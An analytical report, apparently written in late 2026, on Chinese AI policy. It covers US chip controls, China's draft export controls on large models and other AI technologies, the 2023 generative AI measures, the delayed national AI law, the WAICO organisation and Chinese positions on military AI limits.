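In January 2026, senior figures from the leading Chinese AI developers Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States. They named chip controls as one of the constraints, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them import H200 chips.

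Five months later, a manager at Alibaba's cloud business told a conference in Shenzhen that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier models, although it still lagged in computing power. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports the remark but doesn't explain how the manager arrived at the figure. He or she was speaking at an investment event run by the Hong Kong stock exchange, where there is a commercial incentive to sound optimistic, just as companies that wanted import permits in January had an incentive to sound pessimistic.

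The two claims are compatible. A company can stay about three months behind for years, by learning from the leader's published work and using its own chips more efficiently, without having the computing power to overtake. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, and describes China as still short of computing power compared with the United States. A shortage of chips therefore probably constrains Chinese companies, but so far it has not kept them far from the frontier.

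The H200 complicates Beijing's complaint. Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the chip, the best it is allowed to buy. He gave no number, and he had a clear incentive to present the American policy as fair. But if he is right, American law cannot fully explain China's chip shortage.

Beijing's policies partly explain the weak orders. Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to import H200s, and in January the government was reportedly ready to grant it despite a campaign for self-sufficiency. Bessent linked the weak orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. The CAC had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Chinese buyers may also have preferred to rent better chips abroad while they still could.

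If Beijing discourages imports, some of the lost development results from its own choice to seek independence. Its officials would answer that American controls made independence necessary, since a supplier that has cut China off once may do it again. That is reasonable, but it is a different complaint, because the harm then comes largely from distrust, which licences for a few more chips would not remove.

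### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three involve AI, and the others are in biomedicine and solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, says the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

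The bans include AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and high-performance agents for defence or core government networks. Items that require a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), include AI that finds software flaws, designs for certain AI and memory chips, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI processors, and translation technology for China's minority languages.

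The item with the widest commercial reach covers the "core technology" of large models, including their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A company would need a licence to export it if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, training efficiency or volume of use.

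The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the 2-trillion threshold applies to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. Both law firms instead read the draft as treating models trained on important data as a separate item, which would make the control on large models considerably wider.

No Chinese model has come near the first threshold, which is about five times the largest known Chinese training run. Four have passed the second, according to ChinaTalk, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The difference comes from mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small share of a model's parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for every token. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4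 trillion parameters, and its name suggests that 95 billion are active at a time. It would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, far more than developers normally use.

The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because the draft does not name a ranking body and rankings disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify just because many people use it.

Much depends on how a model goes abroad. The table follows the ministry's explanation, which IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, printed in full.

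| How a controlled model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API (a link between programs) | No licence |
| As a light version on the user's own device | No licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
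| On other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The ministry said an automatic licence would usually let a company export as soon as it files the paperwork. Akin cautions that the government has not published all the details.

The comment period ended on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the text as a consultation draft on 3 December. But one part has been in force since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of any listed technology in advance, a step that ChinaTalk says has no precedent in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

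Registration has not stopped open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's social media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so this was not a sudden opening.

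Companies may be adjusting to the draft anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights. The timing suggests that the draft had some influence. But Alibaba could also have commercial reasons for withholding the weights, and American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months.

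### Is Beijing consistent?

In January 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry condemned the American AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights as well as chips, on the day it came out. In a statement carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the ministry called the rule another case of overstretching national security and a gross violation of international trade rules. Twenty-one months later, the same ministry proposed its own licences for model weights, using the same figure as the American rule, 10^26 operations. BIS formally repealed the American weights control on 16 November 2026, one day after comments on the Chinese draft closed.

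In defence of the controls, the ministry said that criminals or other non-state groups could use some of these technologies against critical infrastructure, and that controls would help keep AI "under human control", in the wording of Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. It also said the controls are narrow, follow international practice and target no country.

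Safety is a good reason for the ban on malicious code but a much weaker one for the control on large models. Under the draft, a company needs an ordinary licence to install a 2-trillion-parameter model on one foreign bank's servers, but it can get an automatic licence to publish the same weights worldwide. A rule designed mainly to prevent misuse would treat public release as more dangerous, because hackers could download the weights and nobody could recall them.

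The distinction makes more sense as industrial policy. Open models have won Chinese companies users and influence abroad, while private transfers can give valuable methods to a competitor. ChinaTalk says the control on frontier models mainly protects intellectual property, and that the catalogue in recent years has been a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. An approving commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 says China is building bargaining chips to match America's, with Washington controlling the hardware and Beijing the applications and advanced manufacturing.

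Beijing set a precedent in August 2020, when it added content-recommendation technology to the same catalogue while the Trump administration was forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The ministry said it was protecting "national economic security", according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). It was using the term "security" at least as broadly as Washington does in the curbs Beijing objects to.

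Beijing's claim to follow international practice is partly true, since Washington has also treated AI models as a security matter. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. But if Beijing cites American practice to justify its own rules, it becomes harder for it to call that practice illegitimate.

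Beijing's best defence is that it never opposed export controls as such. Its ministries accuse Washington of *abusing* them, which implies that a proper use exists. The Chinese draft also differs from the American rules: it names no enemy and lets foreigners use Chinese models online, whereas BIS now restricts even the renting of chips.

Both differences have exceptions. The ministry promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in July, so the destination will still matter. China has also acted beyond its borders. When the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, a review led by the NDRC had the purchase reversed. According to ChinaTalk, the new registration rules effectively write that case into export law, so a company could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters.

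The draft is therefore consistent with the narrow objection that Washington singles out China and goes too far, but not with what the commerce ministry said about model weights in January 2025. It is also hard to reconcile with the right to development. For example, a hospital in a poor country might want to run a large, unpublished Chinese model on its own servers to keep patients' records private. It would have to wait for a licence from Beijing, on security grounds that Beijing alone would define.

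## Domestic rules and the delayed AI law

Within China, the government weighs growth against control mainly in its rules for companies that offer AI to the public. The 2023 rules on generative AI are the best-documented example, because both the April draft and the softer July version were published.

### The 2023 rules, clause by clause

The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it into English in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The final version came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the final version, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

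| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | Covers research and development as well as use | Exempt, unless the public in mainland China can use the service |
| Accuracy of outputs | Outputs must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make outputs more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve data on the same four counts |
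| Forbidden outputs | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to regulators |
| Security assessment | Every product offered to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Companies must protect all users | Companies must protect minors |
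| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change to the accuracy clause mattered most. Language models write by predicting likely words, so they sometimes produce false statements. Under the draft, a single false statement would have put the developer in breach. Under the final version, a developer breaks the rule only by failing to take effective measures against errors.

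The training-data clause changed in the same way. The draft's four-part test covered only training data, though the Carnegie Endowment applies it to outputs too. No company could have certified billions of pages of novels, jokes and political arguments as true and objective.

The research exemption partly clarifies the draft, whose Chinese wording can be read as covering research only when it leads to a public service, though a cautious company would not have relied on that reading. *平衡与发展* (Balance and Development), by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, says the explicit exemption greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model. The exemption also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI only in their own offices.

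Retraining a large model can be expensive, and a company often cannot be sure that retraining has removed a particular kind of answer. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* gives the three-month retraining deadline as an example of a burden regulators dropped. The final version still mentions retraining as a way to correct a model but sets no deadline.

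Dropping the fine made much less difference, because its maximum was about $14,000, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu. Regulators can still suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more, and punish violations under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

A few clauses became stricter. Companies must now report illegal content to regulators, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. But the final version was more lenient overall. Cai Peng's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), a clause-by-clause comparison published by the law firm Zhong Lun, judged the final duties more restrained and more encouraging to the industry.

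Regulators continued in this direction when they wrote the technical standards for applying the measures. The final version of one standard, issued in February 2024, dropped some of the draft's strictest security requirements, according to The Diplomat's *China Signals a Loosening of Data and AI Governance* (2024).

### The rules on political content

The CAC conceded much less on politics. Both the draft and the final version require generative AI to respect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The final version also forbids content that harms the nation's image. It dropped the draft's vague ban on anything that might upset the economic or social order, but a regulator could still prohibit most such content under another provision.

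The security assessment follows the same priority. The July version requires it only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase from older internet rules. The phrase can cover any chatbot open to the public, because millions of people could use it to discuss politics. The Diplomat reports that in the first half of 2023, the leading internet companies had to wait for approval before opening their large models to the public. In August, just before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred AI chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

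Approvals then became faster. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie suggests that regulators had grown more confident that companies could control what their models say about politics. Regulators may also have decided that chatbots are less dangerous than social media, because a forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions. On this account, the CAC kept the same political aims but relaxed because it thought it could maintain control with lighter oversight.

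Enforcement has also covered ordinary harms. In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced penalties against generative AI providers. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of its kind. Three companies had restarted services without approval after regulators ordered them offline. Other violations included cloning a user's voice without consent, producing pornography and generating instructions for exposing people's private information.

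### Did economic weakness cause the loosening?

The Carnegie Endowment treats the 2023 rules as part of a longer cycle and divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

- In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, the science ministry led, money poured in and there were few rules.
- In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, the CAC took the lead and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
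- In the "Catch-Up Era", from late 2022 to early 2025, the government loosened its approach and the NDRC gained influence.
- The "Crossroads Era" began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 restored confidence in Chinese AI while the economy stayed weak.

The economic evidence for the third period is substantial. In 2022, China's growth fell to less than half of the previous year's 8.4%. Property investment dropped by 10%, some local governments could not pay salaries, and by 2023 more foreign investment was leaving China than entering it. Protests against the COVID-19 lockdowns in late 2022 also made recovery politically urgent. The NDRC also promoted a procedure in which officials assess how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence.

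But ChatGPT appeared during the same months, and the United States had just restricted China's access to advanced chips. A government that feared falling behind might have loosened its AI rules even if the economy had been booming, so the timing alone does not show which cause mattered more.

China's data rules help distinguish the two explanations. According to The Diplomat, the CAC proposed in October 2023 to exempt many routine transfers of data abroad from security review, such as employee records and details needed for cross-border purchases. The final rules took effect in March 2024. These changes helped foreign companies but did little to close the gap with ChatGPT, which suggests economic motives.

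Other evidence fits the economic explanation less well. Growth recovered to 5.4% in 2023, yet regulators kept loosening AI rules. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang was still calling for "a relaxed environment for the development of the AI industry". The Diplomat attributes the looser rules mainly to a wish to strengthen Chinese companies against American chip controls. But the property slump and youth unemployment persisted despite the recovery, so economic worries may have remained strong. Economic weakness was probably one important cause of the loosening, alongside the fear of falling behind.

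The fourth period has been harder to interpret from the start. After DeepSeek released R1, officials in its home province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. New rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. But the government was also urging state companies and local authorities to adopt AI quickly, and it was in no hurry to pass a general AI law.

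### The AI law in the legislative plans

In its 2017 development plan, the State Council set a goal of establishing an initial framework of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025. Discussion of a comprehensive law grew during the crackdown. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans both listed a draft AI Law among the bills it was preparing for the legislature. The Carnegie Endowment links the delay that followed to the government's turn towards growth.

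In May 2025 the State Council dropped the draft AI Law from its legislative plan. It promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", which could mean one law, several laws or a few amendments. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not moved up the list of priorities.

Zhang Linghan argued in the newspaper Legal Daily that the new wording did not make the AI law less important or urgent. According to Geopolitechs, she pointed out that China had passed its Stamp Tax Law and revised its Company Law even though neither had appeared in every annual plan, and that it had adopted other laws under titles different from the ones originally listed. These cases show that a law can survive such a change, but not that the AI law was still progressing. Zhang also had some reason to be optimistic, since she had co-written a draft.

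The legislature's committee reports for 2025 contained no meaningful update on the AI law, according to Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

In 2026 officials began to promise faster work:

- On 12 March Justice Minister He Rong said China would speed up research on AI legislation, as reported in Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
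- On 11 May the State Council promised in its annual plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, in the translation given by National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).
- On 27 May Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng repeated the promise, as covered in Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026).
- On 31 July, after an NDRC press conference, IT之家 ran the headline *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (NDRC: will speed up the legislative process for the Artificial Intelligence Law).
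- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported.

The wording became somewhat more definite over these eight months. He spoke of research, the State Council spoke of comprehensive legislation, and Wang spoke of a law that would provide the main framework for all the others. The July report is weaker evidence than its headline suggests, because the remarks it includes from NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi concern risk monitoring and AI's effects on jobs and don't mention the law. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

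The formal legislative plans changed less than officials' speeches. The State Council's list of 14 draft laws it planned to submit to the legislature in 2026 did not include the AI law. The legislature's programme, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review. AI appears in a third group, for which "relevant parties" should promptly do research and drafting, and the legislature will schedule a review as circumstances allow. The 2025 plan used almost exactly the same wording.

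By early December the government had published neither a draft nor a date for a first reading. Chinese bills usually go through three readings, so even one introduced early in 2027 would probably not become law until late that year.

The NDRC's growing role may affect the law's content. A law promoted by the economic planners will probably include more about data, computing power and investment than one written by the CAC. The phrase "healthy development" in the plans also suggests this emphasis.

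### One law or many?

Several groups of scholars have drafted their own AI laws. Zhou Hui's team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 that would require developers to get a permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses. Zhang's group published a draft in March 2024 with special requirements for "critical" AI. Scholars at Zhejiang University released another in October 2026, according to Caixin. None has legal force, but they give officials detailed options.

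Zhi Zhenfeng, also of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants China to wait before passing a single AI law. In a Legal Daily interview, Chen Lei's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), he argues that separate rules can be more precise because AI in a hospital and AI in a video app carry different risks. A law covering every use, he says, may contain little except general principles. He thinks China can meanwhile learn from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes, and combine the lessons in one law later.

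The 2023 rules partly support Zhi's argument. The CAC corrected its unworkable draft in only three months. If the same standards had been in a national law, companies might have had to follow them for years.

Zhi says that before passing a comprehensive law, lawmakers should understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well the existing rules work. The last two conditions are practical tests, but the first could postpone the law indefinitely because AI may change faster than lawmakers can learn about it.

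Zhang Linghan argues that some questions need a single, central answer, including the legal status of AI, the division of authority among regulators, and liability. If a hospital uses a diagnostic system that one company built on another's model, and the system harms a patient, separate rules for hospitals and model developers could easily leave it unclear which of the three should pay.

Quan Heng, a member of the legislature and Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, made a related case in a 2025 proposal. Quan argued that existing national laws cover only single elements of AI, such as data or personal information, while local rules have too little authority over systems that operate across the country. The proposal would classify AI applications as prohibited, high-risk, requiring transparency, or low-risk. "Fault-tolerance" provisions would protect companies when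 honest experiments go wrong.

This scheme closely resembles the European Union's AI Act. Geopolitechs thinks China is unlikely to adopt anything so comprehensive, given China's rivalry with the United States, and expects something between a full AI law and the present patchwork. It adds that some American companies have cited China's lack of a national AI law as a reason to keep American rules light. China can then cite those light rules to justify its own restraint.

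The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Zhi also considers liability and the legal use of training data serious gaps. He wants to move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation, because they now rest on ministry regulations, which have less authority. He and Quan both make supporting innovation a high priority. They disagree mainly about timing and how much to put in one document.

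Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, takes a middle position in the same interview. He thinks the law should mainly set out which values everyone in the industry must respect, which body decides each kind of question, and what procedure it follows. The law would set firm safety limits and leave companies some room for trial and error. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merged his remarks and Zhi's into one statement, which makes the two men look more united than they were.

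Dai's approach would suit a fast-moving technology, because regulators could change the details without amending the law. But it would also leave them a great deal of discretion, and what a company may build would still depend largely on later rules.

### New obligations in 2026

China continued to add AI rules while the comprehensive law was delayed. The AI provisions that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported that, at the bill's second reading, the provisions combined support for research, algorithms and computing infrastructure with better ethical standards and stronger risk monitoring. They gave AI oversight a basis in national law, but they are general, and regulators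 still have to work out the details.

In April the government issued measures on the ethics review of AI projects. They are part of a wider system of science ethics rules, in force since December 2023, under which organisations doing sensitive research set up ethics committees. Outside experts then review the riskiest projects again, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve health or safety risks. Ethics reviews can begin during research, a stage exempt from the 2023 measures on generative AI. The system's obvious weakness is that an organisation's own committee does the first review of its projects.

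On 7 September the Supreme People's Court published a 24-point opinion on how judges should handle disputes involving AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Пекин приручает ИИ* (Beijing Tames AI), calls it the first comprehensive set of judicial rules for AI in China. Such an opinion is not a law, but lower courts are expected to follow it, so companies have good reason to treat it as nearly binding.

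Binding rules on algorithms had applied to some Chinese technology companies since 2022, so Vedomosti exaggerates when it writes that the opinion ended a period of complete uncertainty for the sector. The newspaper is more convincing when it argues that Beijing does not want to stifle AI and prefers narrow interventions where the technology threatens personal or public safety.

The State Council took the same position on 16 October, when it reviewed the progress of AI Plus. It called for "differentiated measures tailored to different industries" and stronger risk assessment, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). This approach is close to Zhi's preference for separate rules, although it does not rule out a general law.

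### The gap around capable models

Most of these rules deal with what an AI service shows its users, how it handles their data, or who is liable for harm. Very few deal with the dangerous abilities a highly capable model might have, such as breaking into computer systems or acting outside human control. Neither version of the 2023 measures requires tests for such abilities. The research exemption also allows a company to train a powerful model and use it internally without being subject to the measures.

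China's guidance on these dangers is mainly in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Sixteen Chinese companies also announced voluntary safety commitments around the time of R1's release, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A company that ignores these commitments risks its reputation and perhaps its standing with officials, but it can lose its right to operate if it ignores political censorship rules.

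A comprehensive law could close this gap, depending on its design. Quan's four groups classify AI by its application, but a general-purpose model can have many. The same system may help a student with homework or a hacker with an attack. The European Union faced this problem while negotiating its AI Act and added separate duties for general-purpose models. In November Wang promised safety standards for the "entire life cycle" of AI, which could cover training and internal use as well as public release, but did not say whether companies would have to follow them.

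## International limits that Beijing proposes and accepts

Chinese law puts almost no limit on how capable an AI model may become. An international agreement could set one, and since 2023 China has proposed or signed many statements, resolutions and founding documents on AI. Nearly all of them promise safer or fairer AI, so they are better compared by what each would require a government to do.

### The global statements of 2023 and 2024

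The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the world must keep the technology from becoming a runaway horse and that people need to be able to stop it at critical moments. He also said each country should regulate AI to suit its own conditions, and accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, takes this as a reference to American chip controls. The speech was not binding, but much of what China has proposed since expresses both Zhang's fear of runaway technology and his resentment of American controls.

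Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative three months later, two weeks before Britain hosted an AI safety summit. The initiative went into more detail than Zhang had. It called for risk-based testing, different rules for different tiers of AI, cooperation against terrorist misuse, and AI that "always remains under human control". It also made national sovereignty a separate principle.

A government that followed the initiative fully would have to set up a testing system and make its AI traceable enough for others to review. But it would decide for itself which risks count, who does the testing and what happens to a model that fails. The initiative has no deadlines, thresholds or inspections. A company could train a model a hundred times larger than any built so far without breaching the initiative, provided its government was satisfied that people were still in control.

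The parts aimed at other countries are more definite. The equal right to develop AI and the objection to technological monopolies would require Washington to change its export policy. China would have to make much smaller changes. It called for open-source AI in the initiative at about the time the CAC blocked Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing open models. This clash is described as awkward in an editor's note in Huang's article.

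In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration on AI ethics that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang notes that this pledge would have banned some of China's own practices. Because the declaration was non-binding, China could sign it without changing them.

China joined the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries in a declaration on frontier AI at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together, develop policies based on them, and meet again. They accepted that these policies might differ by country, and none promised to hold back a model.

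China's delegate, the science vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI, which was close to the initiative's wording. This principle is compatible with limits that apply equally to every country. It would exclude only unequal limits, such as one that let the current leaders keep models that everyone else had to forgo. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal in roughly this way, and China is one of the five countries that benefit.

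On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies to test new models before and after release. China was not part of the group, but its absence is weak evidence of reluctance because the British hosts had reserved that session for like-minded countries. At later summits, China didn't sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, but it signed the Paris statement in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign and which contained much less about catastrophic risk.

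The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the equipment, skills and institutions they need to use AI. Following the resolution would mean training foreign engineers, sharing technology and keeping markets open to foreign AI companies. The only limits it arguably sets are on trade restrictions. Like almost all Assembly resolutions, it is only a recommendation. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March, and the United States supported the Chinese one in July. Agreement came easily partly because neither resolution required much of any government.

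China has since organised support for this agenda through a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building, which it chairs jointly with Zambia. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) puts the group at eighty countries and UN bodies.

### What WAICO can do

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, along with an action plan for global AI governance. The proposal had little detail at first. According to CGTN (2026), the official reasons for it were to practise multilateralism and to answer developing countries' call to close the digital technology gap.

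The founding agreement, which 29 countries signed in July 2026, is much more specific. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through it article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to:

- match members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- help members to build up their AI capacity;
- coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
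- support joint research and open-source AI;
- promote global AI governance, in step with the work of the UN;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Only the third of these comes close to a restriction. If members agreed on a safety standard, companies might have to meet it to sell their models in those countries. But nothing on the list involves inspecting laboratories, licensing models or punishing members. WAICO's remit also excludes military AI, where a loss of control might do the most damage.

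WAICO's Council, which includes all the members, makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a proposal passes with two-thirds of those present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 members, and that a single vote could do so if there were only three. Both figures look one too low. With 29 members, 20 must attend, and two-thirds of 20 means at least 14 votes. With three members, two must attend and both must vote in favour, unless one abstains.

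His underlying worry is still reasonable, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first member to ratify, according to the Shanghai business outlet Yicai. WAICO then had a headquarters city and many signatories, but still needed two more ratifications.

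The spokesperson counted 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37: the 29 that signed in Shanghai and eight that joined soon afterwards, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, also repeats a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. By ordinary population figures, the share is closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The list does not include India, Nigeria, Mexico, Egypt, the United States or any member of the European Union.

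China is the only WAICO member whose companies build models near the frontier, so a WAICO limit on AI capability would in practice restrict only China. Beijing has no obvious reason to propose one.

WAICO's money will come mainly from members' annual contributions, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. Companies, individuals and other governments can also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving. These funding and withdrawal rules are among the few firm obligations in the agreement.

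### WAICO and the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Neither can make binding law, and according to Magliveras, no UN treaty to regulate AI is under discussion.

China calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, yet it has founded a separate organisation, WAICO, based in Shanghai. The official position is that WAICO will support the UN's work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was friendly, but he traced WAICO to a Chinese proposal rather than a UN request.

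Magliveras thinks that WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from its discussions. This is possible, but members would have to agree to bind themselves, and many joined to obtain technology. Basu's prediction is more modest and more likely to come true. He expects China to build agreement inside WAICO first and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN, where 37 or 38 votes out of 193 are a useful start.

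### A voice for poorer countries, or influence for China

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher and member of a UN advisory body, makes the case for WAICO in Global Times (2026). He argues that existing rule-making has too often sidelined developing countries, which want both help with AI and a part in writing the rules, and that most earlier intergovernmental bodies on AI paid little attention to this. There is a good deal of truth in his argument. Much of the early work on AI principles took place in the Group of Seven and the OECD, which consist mostly of rich countries and give no vote to countries like Lesotho and Laos, which can vote in WAICO.

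Critics reply that China designed the organisation, hosts it and has by far the most technology to offer. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that institutions shape practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks, even when they have little formal power. On this view, WAICO can spread Beijing's approach without replacing any existing body, by making state control of information and a small role for human rights law seem normal to the officials who take part. Basu adds that Chinese language models could have the same effect, since one might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it.

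Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, is less impressed, describing WAICO in the same collection as mostly a grouping of projects that China was already running with individual countries. She thinks Chinese models and infrastructure are more likely to spread norms than anything the Council writes. Her description seems the best so far, although she wrote it only weeks after the signing.

The two sides' claims are compatible. A poor country can get useful training from WAICO and more say at the UN, and China can gain influence by providing them. Governments may well understand this when they join. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions, but the July signings have made that remark out of date. His broader point still holds that these countries like to keep several partners and seldom adopt China's whole outlook. WAICO requires little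 of its members, so joining it is not much of an endorsement.

Critics of WAICO could give more weight to one inducement, the easier export terms promised for cooperation among its members. If China's final export controls keep those terms, membership will affect who gets Chinese technology, and members may hesitate to vote against the host country.

WAICO's first leaders and projects should give an early sign of which view is closer to the truth. The organisation is serving its members if they can use its money to adapt an American or French model, but the critics will have been mostly right if every project runs on Chinese models and cloud services.

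### Military and nuclear limits

China has supported limits on AI weapons less consistently than civilian AI declarations, because some of the proposed limits would restrict capabilities that armies want.

The longest-running talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. At a UN meeting in Geneva in April 2018, China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. China's definition of these weapons is narrow. A weapon must be lethal, operate without any human involvement throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn in ways its makers did not expect. Few militaries would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and the ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but could be ordered to return. In December 2023, China abstained when 152 countries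 voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

China has also become less willing to sign declarations on military AI in general. The main series comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first declaration, a general call to action issued in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint that about 60 countries accepted in Seoul in September 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

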